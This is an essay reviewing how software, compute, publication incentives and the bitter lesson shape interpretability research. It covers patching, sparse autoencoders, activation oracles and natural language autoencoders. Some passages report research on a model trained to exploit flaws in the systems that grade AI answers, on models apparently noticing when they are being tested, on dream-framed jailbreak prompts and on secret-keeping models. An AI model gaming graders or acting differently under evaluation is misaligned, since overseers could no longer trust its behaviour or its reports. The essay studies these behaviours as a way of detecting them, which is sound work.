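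Downloadable dictionaries raise a similar problem. Training transcoders for every layer takes a lot of compute, as Hanna and colleagues point out, but once someone has shared them, other users need only download them and run a little extra computation. Sharing therefore saves those users most of the compute as well as most of the work. If this affects what researchers choose to study, research with dictionaries should cluster on the models that have them. When Hanna and colleagues published, their list of ready transcoders covered Gemma 2 2B, a one-billion-parameter Llama and the Qwen 3 models up to 14 billion parameters. A researcher who wanted to study a larger model with the same tool had to train new transcoders first.

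### Which models the tools make easy to study

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked for this kind of clustering across interpretability as a whole. From the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of the field, they kept the 184 that ran experiments on the internals of transformers with public weights. For each paper, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%, even though much better open models were available for part of that time. In 2019 and 2020, the median newly released open model was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

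These figures cover the field only up to 2024, and the papers all came from one survey's reference list. Where a model had no exam score, the team estimated one from models of similar size. The team suggests that engineering barriers partly explain the gap. This is plausible, but large models also need expensive hardware, and some researchers chose small models on purpose. The early TransformerLens documentation promotes the field partly on the grounds that a small model in a free online notebook is enough for many important problems.

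The choice of model affects the choice of method. Exact patching is quick enough on small models that researchers have little need for gradients. Libraries that made small models easy to use therefore also encouraged patching. This effect weakens as the tools move to larger models.

Interpretability tools now exist for the largest open models. *vLLM-Lens*, a 2026 post, introduces a library released through a UK government GitHub account and reports experiments on models of up to a trillion parameters. The library is an add-on to vLLM, an engine that runs language models quickly by spreading them over many chips and handling many requests together. Testing three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.5 took under four and a half minutes on four machines. In a separate test, which generated 1,000 answers with a 30-billion-parameter model and saved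 one layer's activations, the library was about 45 times faster than TransformerLens and 11 times faster than the NNsight version then available. A newer version of NNsight closes most of that gap on a single chip.

Studying larger models can also produce different results. The post cites Read and colleagues (2026), who found signs that Kimi K2.5 recognized when it was being evaluated, but did not find these signs in smaller models.

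But vLLM-Lens gains its speed by supporting fewer methods. It works only with the residual stream, where it can save activations, add steering vectors and pass activations to "activation oracles", which are activation verbalizers that answer questions. Patching single heads or neurons requires new code. Gradient attribution is hard because vLLM is designed to generate text and doesn't keep the information a backward pass needs. Someone who uses this tool to study the very largest open models will therefore find probes, steering and verbalizers easiest to use. If software strongly influences the choice of method, gradient methods should become less common in work on these models, even though exhaustive patching takes the most compute there.

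### Whether coding agents weaken the software lottery

AI agents that write code should reduce the advantage of methods that already have a library, but experience so far is mixed. The vLLM-Lens developers found that agents could add new hooks to their library fairly easily, but had trouble reasoning about the internals of vLLM, whose plugin system has little documentation. Larson is building a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude to draft TransformerLens adapters for new models, and hopes to eventually automate the whole job.

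Adapters suit an agent because a program can check them. TransformerLens runs the wrapped model and the original on the same text and compares the outputs. A new interpretability experiment has no original to compare with, and its errors can be hard to see. Dumas gives an example from Hugging Face's Transformers, the library most researchers use to load open models. In version 4.54, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began to return their activations directly instead of as the first item in a collection. Code that still took the first item got the activations for only the first sentence in the batch. Many experiments kept running and produced wrong numbers without warning. Well-tested shared tools protect against such mistakes, so they remain useful even when new code takes little effort to write.

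Agents may also make already popular tools and methods more popular. *The software space of science* (Wu and Murray, 2026) notes that language models tend to write Python, which strengthens a language that already dominates machine learning. An agent trained on thousands of examples of Grad-CAM and few of SPEX would probably suggest Grad-CAM to a user who asks how to explain an image classifier.

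Coding agents should help some methods more than others. They can save a researcher the work of coding SPEX, with its masks and error-correcting codes, but training a new set of transcoders still takes just as much compute. If coding effort was the main obstacle, complicated methods that don't need compute-heavy training should now spread faster than before. Downloadable dictionaries should keep most of their advantage, since they spare researchers that training.

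### Measuring the size of the effect

Researchers can find out how much a library matters without relying on interviews. Wu and Murray mapped 520 tools across 1.3 million publications, using software names that a program had extracted from the text of published papers. Their data end in 2021, before TransformerLens was released, and a paper can mention a tool without using it. But the same approach could track interpretability methods before and after a library adds them.

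Comparing the number of papers before and after a software release would mislead, because developers tend to add what people are already asking for. The count needs a comparison group, and for TransformerLens 3.0 this could be the models that the library had always supported. The release added many architectures at once without changing patching's accuracy or the compute it needs. Suppose that papers patching the newly supported models rose from 10 a year to 30, while papers patching the always-supported models rose from 100 to 150. The first group tripled and the second grew by half, so the release would account for roughly a doubling. Because NNsight could already open most of the newly supported models, the doubling would reflect convenience rather than access. The same count for gradient methods would show whether the release had changed the balance between patching and gradient methods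 or increased the use of both.

The Qwen 3 family allows a similar comparison for dictionaries. Hanna and colleagues released transcoders for its standard models up to 14 billion parameters, but not for the 32-billion-parameter model. If studies of the 14-billion-parameter model grew faster than studies of the larger one after the release, mainly in work that used transcoders, the most likely reason would be that the transcoders were available to download. If patching studies of the 14-billion-parameter model grew just as much, the cause would more likely be its size or general popularity.

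## How publication and progress metrics steer the choice

A researcher who needs a paper by the next deadline has good reason to pick a newly popular method, even if its explanations are incorrect. Many obvious extensions have not been tried, and reviewers already know what comparisons to ask for. If the method also comes with a score that is easy to compute, one graph is enough to show progress.

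SAEs fit this description well. A researcher can get a new paper by changing the sparsity penalty, the training data, the layer or the model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe seven variants that differ mainly in how they decide which dictionary entries may be active. Researchers can also produce patching papers quickly, since there is always another behavior whose circuit nobody has looked for, but there is no obvious score on which the new circuit beats the previous paper's. Attribution patching falls in between, because researchers can show that a new version agrees more closely with real patching. If incentives affect the choice of method, they should favor SAEs most.

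The general idea predates interpretability. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), a paper on peer review, cites a 1991 result by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom that rewards for measurable tasks can draw effort away from tasks that are harder to measure. It also cites a 2016 model by Smaldino and McElreath in which selecting researchers by their publications spreads weaker methods even though nobody cheats.

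Popularity can also make a method better. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) point out that a recognized method attracts follow-up work and tuning that improve its results. Nobody learns what the same effort would have done for a rival. The choice of tasks can also change which model ranks first. Dehghani and colleagues ranked 55 language models on each of the 70 possible selections of four tasks from the eight in SuperGLUE, and six different models came first in at least one ranking.

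### What researchers said about waves, benchmarks and reviewers

Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 people between November 2022 and May 2023, for about an hour each, and asked how language processing had changed during their careers. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, and the team found some participants through recommendations.

Many participants said that an influential paper sets off a wave of work applying its method to one task after another. Once the easy extensions run out, papers on the method's flaws become more prominent. One participant called the wave "land grab stuff", and most gave such work low status, but it attracted citations. One joked that they could find their own examples by sorting their publications from most to least cited. Others had done such work early in their careers in case their riskier projects failed. These waves can be large. In 2021,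 46.7% of papers in the field's main archive cited BERT, a language model that Google had released in 2018.

Many participants said that the field rewards benchmark results above everything else, and one said that the typical paper's immediate goal is to gain another 2% and get a bold entry in the table. Others thought that benchmarks had helped people exchange ideas and had displaced elegant techniques that performed poorly.

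One participant warned that peer reviewers give bad reviews, which are now fatal, to anyone who tries to "break the paradigm". More commonly, participants complained that the field had grown too fast and relied on inexperienced reviewers. Interpretability may have the same problem. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability across three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth.

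The history of SAEs looks like one of these waves, with influential papers in 2023, many new variants in 2024 and prominent negative results in 2025. But a wave would also form if researchers simply thought an idea was promising. The interviews predate most work on SAEs, and they can't show why anyone chose a particular interpretability method.

Interpretability also has fewer agreed benchmarks than the rest of language processing, so its publication incentives may differ. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that reviewers can accept a paper solely for the novelty of its method but may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". That would favor inventing methods over checking whether they work. Their most direct evidence comes from a 2025 workshop on practical uses of interpretability, where 21.8% of submissions drew criticism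 from at least one reviewer for offering too little that anyone could act on. Reviewers at a workshop on that subject were likely to raise the point, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary conferences.

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) calculated in *From Insights to Actions* that a random interpretability or analysis paper from two leading conferences in 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper. This comparison was between research areas, so it doesn't show whether citations steer researchers toward particular interpretability methods.

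### Google DeepMind's year of measuring reconstruction

The clearest account of a metric steering interpretability research comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind gave the team's two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. During 2024, the team measured its progress with two numbers. The first, L0, is the average number of dictionary entries active at once, and lower is better. The second is a measure of reconstruction, such as "loss recovered":

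$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here L_model is the language model's ordinary prediction error, L_SAE is its error when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation, and L_zero is its error when zeros replace it. If the three errors are 2.0, 2.2 and 12, the SAE recovers 98% of the loss. Researchers plot this score against L0 and count a new design as an improvement if its curve lies above the old one.

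Two of the team's papers followed this pattern. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) presented a design that needed half as many active entries for a similar quality of reconstruction. Three months later, in *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) beat that design with another. In both studies, people could interpret the dictionary entries of the new and old designs about equally well. The score had improved twice with no clear change in interpretability, which the SAEs were meant to provide. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that their two metrics "do not paint the full picture".

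The team's later assessment was much harsher. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, says that the team made "significant tactical errors" and progressed much more slowly than it could have. It had started on SAEs hoping they would give an interpretable description of any activation. Six months after the paper that started the wave of SAE research, it had learned little about whether they could. It had shown that SAEs could be scaled to frontier models and had found designs with lower reconstruction error. Zero error would have been excellent but was unrealistic, and nobody could say how much error was acceptable or what an SAE with a given error would be good for. Even the 98% in the example above corresponds to a rise in error from 2.0 to 2.2, which is roughly the rise that would result from training the language model with several times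 less compute.

The team learned more from proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a larger goal. In a 2025 post describing the first big test, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. They tried using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised with tricks not seen in training. The team expected a detector built from a few SAE entries to ignore accidental patterns in the training data and therefore cope better with new tricks, but it did worse than a simple linear classifier on the raw activations. Smith and colleagues say this result alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups had found similar problems on other tasks. The team then made SAE research a lower priority and suggested the field had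 over-invested in it. It still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

This is one team's judgment in hindsight, and we can't know what would have happened in 2024 with different metrics. It is still strong evidence that skilled researchers can keep working on an easy metric without answering their main question, but weaker evidence that publication was the cause. The Google DeepMind team says it has a lot of freedom to pursue long-term goals, and it attributes some poor decisions to a taste for "exciting" and "fancy" techniques, which it sees in its own members too. Researchers could have that taste even with secure jobs and no need to publish.

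Reconstruction error also distinguishes similar SAE designs more reliably than most other metrics. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four closely related designs three times each and scored them on 34 metrics. Only seven metrics distinguished the designs with any confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different design scored best in each round of training. A researcher can therefore show a small improvement most easily with the reconstruction score, whether or not that score measures anything useful. The score can also be misleading. *SAEBench* (2025), which introduced a broader set of tests, found that a design called Matryoshka reconstructed activations slightly less well than its rivals but separated concepts far better.

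### Causal claims without stated assumptions

Reviewers also influence methods through the evidence they accept. If a good faithfulness score is enough to publish a claim about a mechanism, authors have little reason to discuss what could make the score misleading. Most of the ten papers in the first audit by Lin and Liu relied at least partly on such a score without stating the assumptions behind it.

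One person coded those papers, which came from four areas of interpretability. Six discussed some of their assumptions. Both papers that clearly separated the score from the assumptions were mainly about how such scores can fail.

Two people independently coded the 30 papers in the second audit. They counted 19 papers that used a score in place of stated assumptions if disagreements were resolved in the papers' favor, and 26 if they were not. Agreement between the coders was modest, at 0.43 on this question and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another coder's labels matched the final ones even less well. Lin and Liu don't treat these counts as a measure of how common the practice is.

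On the stricter count, all six SAE papers used a score as a substitute, compared with two of the seven on activation patching, though these samples are tiny. Lin and Liu think well-known warnings about misleading patching results had made researchers in that area more careful. If so, it was easier to publish a causal claim with an SAE than with patching, which would be an incentive to use SAEs. But the audit had no comparison group of rejected papers, so it can't show that reviewers rewarded the omission.

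Lin and Liu propose a disclosure rule for conferences to add to their submission checklists:

1. The abstract states whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. If it claims a cause, the abstract names the strategy for identifying it.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the authors test it directly, show how the conclusions change if it is violated, or say what finding would count against it.
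5. The authors discuss what happens to their conclusions if key assumptions fail.

They apply the rule to the 2023 paper that found a circuit for sentences like the John and Mary one. The paper would have had to state that the circuit included every route by which GPT-2 found the name, that patching did not switch on a dormant route, and that the difference between the two names' scores captured the behavior. It would also have had to test the first two assumptions.

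One objection is that authors would fill the new section with boilerplate. Lin and Liu reply that reviewers need guidance on telling serious assumptions from perfunctory ones. A bigger problem is that researchers who disclose an untested assumption when others don't can make their papers look weaker by comparison. That is a good reason for conferences to require the section instead of leaving it to individual authors.

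### Rewards for criticism

Researchers can also build a career on showing that a popular method fails. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), including two members of the DeepMind team, published largely negative results in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but promising results kept disappearing when they found a stronger baseline. Critical work has continued since. For example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs with random baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

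Criticism can have an advantage with reviewers. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) found that critiques of existing practice dominated the position papers it examined. It suggests that a specific complaint about a benchmark is easy to check and gives the author a distinct result for others to cite. Position papers are not typical, since they exist to argue for something, but the same rewards that encourage follow-up papers could also produce the wave of criticism that Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees described.

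The corrections are slow and often hard to find. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper later showed that each was partly right and that their different methods had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues add that replications and small negative results often end up in forum posts, chat servers and private messages. Smith and colleagues, for example, published their negative results on SAEs as a post because they didn't think the results would make a good paper. Someone who reads only conference papers will therefore tend to think too highly of popular methods.

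DeepMind's change of course shows that a leading team can give up a metric it was doing well on. This would be harder for a doctoral student with two papers on SAE designs and a third in progress.

### Separating incentives from cost and software

No study has yet separated the effect of incentives from those of cost and software. All three changed together for SAEs. Laboratories released downloadable dictionaries as the number of SAE papers grew, so that growth fits all three explanations.

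A better test would use a change in rewards that didn't affect compute or software. Suppose one conference began requiring every paper on a new SAE design to compare it with a simple linear classifier on a practical task, while a similar conference kept its old rules. If the share of interpretability submissions about SAEs fell from 30% to 20% at the first conference and from 30% to 28% at the second, the rule would account for a drop of about eight percentage points. The count would have to include rejected papers, because otherwise a change in what reviewers accepted could look like a change in what researchers chose to study. Some authors might also avoid the rule by sending the same work to the second conference, so the study would need to track whether individual researchers had changed their methods or only their venue.

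## Whether the bitter lesson favors learned interpretability methods

Researchers may also choose trained tools because they expect them to keep improving. A laboratory with more compute can train an SAE or an activation verbalizer for longer and on more data, whereas occlusion works the same way regardless of compute. If methods that benefit from more compute eventually outperform the others, investing in them makes sense even before they are the best available. Whether the bitter lesson supports this argument depends on what it claims and whether it applies to interpretability.

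### Sutton's argument and two readings of it

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin, because computation gets exponentially cheaper. The available compute hardly changes during a single research project, so the easiest way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, but much more compute becomes available over a somewhat longer period, and the built-in knowledge tends to make the system too complicated to use that compute well. Progress levels off, and a more general method that can use the compute overtakes the system.

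Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with a learned estimate of how good each position was. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models that did more computation beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit.

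Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a "hard" and a "soft" reading of the bitter lesson. The hard reading is that scale is all anyone needs, and the soft reading is that methods that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to methods that rely on computation. The soft reading generalizes from past cases, so it applies to interpretability only if interpretability resembles those cases.

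Rogers doubts that even language models closely resemble Sutton's examples of the bitter lesson. They learn from text that people wrote, and she quotes Sutton's remark in a 2025 interview that language models are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs, but people have to keep supplying facts about the world.

Interpretability is somewhere in between. Researchers can collect as many activations from a network as they want and intervene on it as often as their compute allows, so data about the network are as easy to generate as games of Go. But these data don't come with English descriptions, which verbalizers learn to write from human text, labeled examples or another language model's summaries.

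### The lesson as a case against interpretability

Some people use the bitter lesson to dismiss interpretability altogether. They argue that interpretability leads to customized systems full of human ideas, which simple systems with more compute will overtake. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) denies that the results have to be customized, using the example of how transformers keep track of word order. Early transformers gave each position in the text its own code, which limited how much text a model could handle. Researchers studied the representations that transformers learned, identified the problem and designed codes that scaled better, which helped make today's very long inputs possible. More compute alone would not have been enough, and the new codes assumed nothing about how knowledge is organized.

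This counters the claim that analysis can only produce brittle, hand-built systems. It is weaker support for the methods compared here, because Potts counts the work as interpretability only "in a broad sense" and doesn't attribute it to patching, gradients or SAEs.

Another problem with the dismissal is that Sutton's lesson is about building capable systems, and someone who patches a model to find out why it gave an answer isn't building anything into it. His essay does threaten interpretability where he says that the contents of minds are endlessly complex and that people should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. If neural networks are also that complex, no short explanation of one will be complete, whichever method produced it.

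### Steinhardt's proposal

Jacob Steinhardt, of the research group Transluce, takes the lesson as advice on how to do interpretability. Steinhardt (2025), in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, proposes training AI assistants to do it, in three steps:

1. Find a task that an assistant can do well only if it has learned something important about the inside of a network. His examples are predicting the results of interventions and finding neurons whose ablation turns a behavior on or off.
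2. Train an assistant on a large amount of data from this task, until it is better than people at understanding that network.
3. Make what it has learned available to people, either by forcing the information through a narrow channel that they can read or by rewarding clear explanations during training.

More data and compute should then give a better assistant, so Steinhardt considers this approach the most in line with the bitter lesson. The approach also changes the argument for sparse features. He values them because people can inspect them, and he would be happy to replace them with something more structured, such as logical formulas. The proposal depends most on its first step, because if an assistant can do the task without understanding the network, more compute will make it better at the task but no better at interpretability.

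### How three trained interpreters work

The Predictive Concept Decoder (PCD) is Transluce's own example. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's eight-billion-parameter chat model:

1. They cut web text into passages of 48 tokens and had Llama read the first 32.
2. An encoder took the activations at tokens 17 to 32 from a middle layer. It compared each activation with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and kept only the 16 strongest.
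3. A decoder, which was a copy of Llama with some extra trainable weights, received these concepts and predicted the last 16 tokens of the passage. The encoder and decoder trained together, so the encoder learned to pass on useful concepts.
4. The team then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama had assumed about a user, such as whether the user was married.

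The encoder never receives the question, so it cannot tailor its concepts to the answer. To score the concepts, the team had one model describe each concept from the texts that activated it most, and a second model use that description to predict which other texts would activate the concept. They scored the decoder on user attributes left out of its training and on unusual behavior. In one test, prompts tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions as part of a dream. The PCD recognized the harmful action about 50% of the time, while every other method, including asking Llama, stayed below 30%.

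Activation Oracles take in activations directly, without such a narrow channel. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts containing placeholder tokens followed by a question in ordinary English, and added the activations they wanted to study at the placeholder positions. They trained the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a chat model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the activations. The last kind needs no labels, so any text can supply more of it. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an eight-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one.

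Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. In the Taboo task, a model gives hints about a word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On three of four such auditing tasks, oracles matched or beat the best competing method of any kind. They also needed no special setup for each task, unlike most competing methods.

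A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns to describe activations without labeled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built NLAs at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy, the verbalizer, takes an activation in place of a word and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that description alone.

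1. Another Claude model summarizes many texts, imagining what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Without this start, some early runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved.
2. The verbalizer then describes new activations. Reinforcement learning rewards it when the reconstructor gets close to the original, and a penalty discourages it from drifting away from its initial writing style.
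3. At the same time, the reconstructor trains on the verbalizer's latest descriptions.

The main score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here h is the real activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructions give 0.3, the score is 0.7. The summaries alone brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and further training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

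Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to an AI agent that was auditing a model with a hidden motive. Training documents about a made-up research paper had taught the model about supposed flaws in the systems that grade AI answers, and the model exploited them. Agents with an NLA could discover the motive without access to the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. This is the best evidence that a learned verbalizer can outperform an older tool on a task with a known answer. But the NLA started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights held traces of those documents. Some of its output could have come from those weights rather than from the activation it was describing.

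### What improves with training and what levels off

All three systems improve with more training, though not on every measure. The PCD got steadily better at predicting text, and it improved on the jailbreak tests as its training data grew from 9 million to 72 million tokens. But the quality of its concepts leveled off between 72 million and 144 million tokens. Huang and colleagues looked for the cause by training SAEs on the same data. Ordinary SAEs with 50 active entries kept improving and overtook the PCD. SAEs trained to preserve the model's output, which is closer to what a PCD does, also leveled off. Predicting behavior may be too easy a task for the encoder to keep learning new concepts from it.

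The narrow channel, which lets people check the PCD's answers, also made it less successful on the most complicated jailbreak. Removing the channel more than tripled the PCD's success rate there, even though the decoder had never trained without it.

Activation Oracles benefited from more varied training data as well as more of it. Karvonen and colleagues added three kinds of training data one at a time, and 10 of 12 combinations of model and test did best with all three. With the number of examples fixed at 400,000, a more varied mixture still did better on most tests, and increasing the number to a million improved results further. On a test of facts about invented people, accuracy rose from about 5% to 14% in the open models. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the extra data made no clear difference for that model.

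For NLAs, FVE rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain requires multiplying the total number of steps by the same factor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations also became more informative, although some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on one set of classification questions. Writing quality declined, and the share of false claims about the text remained substantial and roughly constant.

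*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives the clearest warning against using the reconstruction score alone to decide how long to train. The paper followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds each. Every test score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, and the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words and concepts that the researchers had injected. But they stopped improving at telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and they got worse at showing when a book was written and which technique the model had used on a mathematics problem.

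Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce false claims by having a judge model reward true statements and penalize false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, since vague claims are less likely to be wrong. Using the judge only in a short phase of 50 rounds at the end worked much better.

These results cover a narrow range of training data, a factor of 16 at most for the PCD and 2.5 in the Activation Oracle comparison. In chess and Go, the bitter lesson took decades of growth in computing to become clear. These experiments show that the systems respond to more training, but not that their lead over hand-designed methods will widen.

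### Models built to be interpretable

The widest range, three orders of magnitude of compute, comes from a different approach, in which developers make the language model itself easier to interpret. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes models that the company Guide Labs trained this way. A module near the end of each network expresses the internal state as a sum of concepts and a remainder, so the score for each possible next word is exactly the sum of their contributions. To get the concepts, the team extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into about 33,000, and trained an annotator that labeled more than a trillion tokens of text.

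Madsen and colleagues found a small gap in ability between these models and ordinary ones, which stayed constant as compute increased. But the interpretability measures improved with compute. Larger models predicted the labeled concepts more accurately and relied more on concepts and less on the remainder. The company's largest model, Steerling-8B, scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much training compute.

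This is encouraging, although the company tested its own product with its own measures. Training also pushed the models toward the labeled concepts, so some improvement on those measures was to be expected. The exact sum shows how much a concept contributed to a word, but not whether the concept's label is accurate.

These results also do not fit the bitter lesson neatly. A library of 33,000 human-readable concepts is built-in human knowledge, which Sutton would expect to hold a system back eventually. The library had not held the model back at eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The method works only for models trained this way, so it cannot explain existing ones.

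### Whether the training score measures understanding

With extra compute, chess programs won more games and speech recognizers got more words right, which is what people wanted from them. A learned interpreter gets better at predicting text, answering training questions or reconstructing activations, but none of these is the same as faithfulness.

A PCD can predict the next words from concepts that reveal the passage's topic, even if Llama doesn't use those concepts. Huang and colleagues trained the PCD on the words that actually came next because training it to match Llama's predictions worked slightly worse. An NLA can similarly reconstruct an activation by repeating the text that produced it. Bazzani and Mossing trained a version that received 12 neighboring activations, and it copied an average of 11 consecutive tokens from the text. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens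 of the text reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for that NLA, so most of the score could be achieved without describing what the model was doing.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that its account of the activation's role is true. Suppose the description is "this state responds to words like 'sorry', and the model is deciding to soften bad news". The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The second half is the explanation, and replacing it with a false one would change the score only as much as the new words change the reconstruction.

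Anthropic's own tests partly answer this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description in which Claude planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit", changed the word to "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to Claude's activation. At sufficient strength, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes, and about half the attempts changed the ending to the new rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept that this links the description to the behavior, but they point out that the evidence comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score, and doesn't settle whether the state is a plan, a belief or just a tendency to produce certain words.

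NLA outputs are hardest to check where they would be most useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested without saying so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those Claude never mentioned a test. The rate generally fell when the team made the prompts more realistic. But as Šekrst and Geld note, it would also fall if the NLA were detecting a state that only registers artificial-looking prompts, and there is no record of what Claude believed to check the NLA against.

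*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the distinction between identifying an activation and explaining it. Using one published NLA for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, it measured how often the reconstructor could pick the right description of an activation over an alternative. When the alternatives described activations from other conversations, the reconstructor picked the right description in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were copies of the right description with a single claim changed, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", it succeeded only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Rewording the description without changing its meaning made little difference, so the verbalizer and reconstructor had not simply developed a private code.

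The second result comes from 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 73%. Comparing the reconstruction with the real activation, which a human reader never has, should have made the task easier. But Denamganaï treated the NLA's original description as true, and NLAs make many false claims. Where the original claim was false, there was no reason to expect it to beat the altered one, which would pull the result toward 50%. All the altered claims were about the text of the conversation, so the experiment didn't test claims about the model's reasoning.

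Still, the result agrees with what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found when they deleted single claims from descriptions. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Reconstruction is good evidence that a description belongs to a particular activation, but not that any one sentence in it is true.

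### Whether an oracle's confidence is informative

Mistakes would matter less if an interpreter signaled when it was likely to be wrong. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested whether four oracles do this, for models of 8 to 27 billion parameters, using the secret-word game with 20 possible words. They compared several ways to estimate confidence in each answer, with 6,000 samples for each pairing of method and oracle. The table gives the lowest and highest result across the four oracles.

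| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | Calibration error | Chance that a correct answer gets more confidence than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 40–53% |
| Probability the oracle gives to its answer | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 67–91% |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 72–89% |
| Scores for all 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 92–96% |

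Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time and was right 22% of the time, which gives an error of 0.78. Stated confidence was useless for every oracle, and for one it was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones.

Scoring all 20 possible words worked far better than letting the oracles write freely, and it also produced more correct answers. When the oracles wrote freely, most of their mistakes were generic words such as "secret" or "password", even when the right word was the most likely of the 20. So the activations and the oracle together held more information than the written answer showed.

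An auditor looking for an unknown motive has no list of 20 candidates, but can still sample many answers and check how often they agree. This is a simple way to use extra compute to get a more trustworthy result. However, Torrielli and colleagues could measure its reliability only because they knew the secret words. Their comparison also provides no evidence that larger oracles are more accurate. The smallest oracle, for an eight-billion-parameter model, gave the most correct answers when it could choose from the list, although the oracles differed in too many ways for a fair test of size.

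### Perturbation also absorbs compute

The bitter lesson doesn't clearly favor trained interpreters over perturbation. Sutton named both search and learning as methods that scale with compute, and patching is a form of search. A researcher with more compute can patch more components on more prompts, then pairs of components, then larger groups. SPEX can likewise use extra runs to find more of the combinations that matter.

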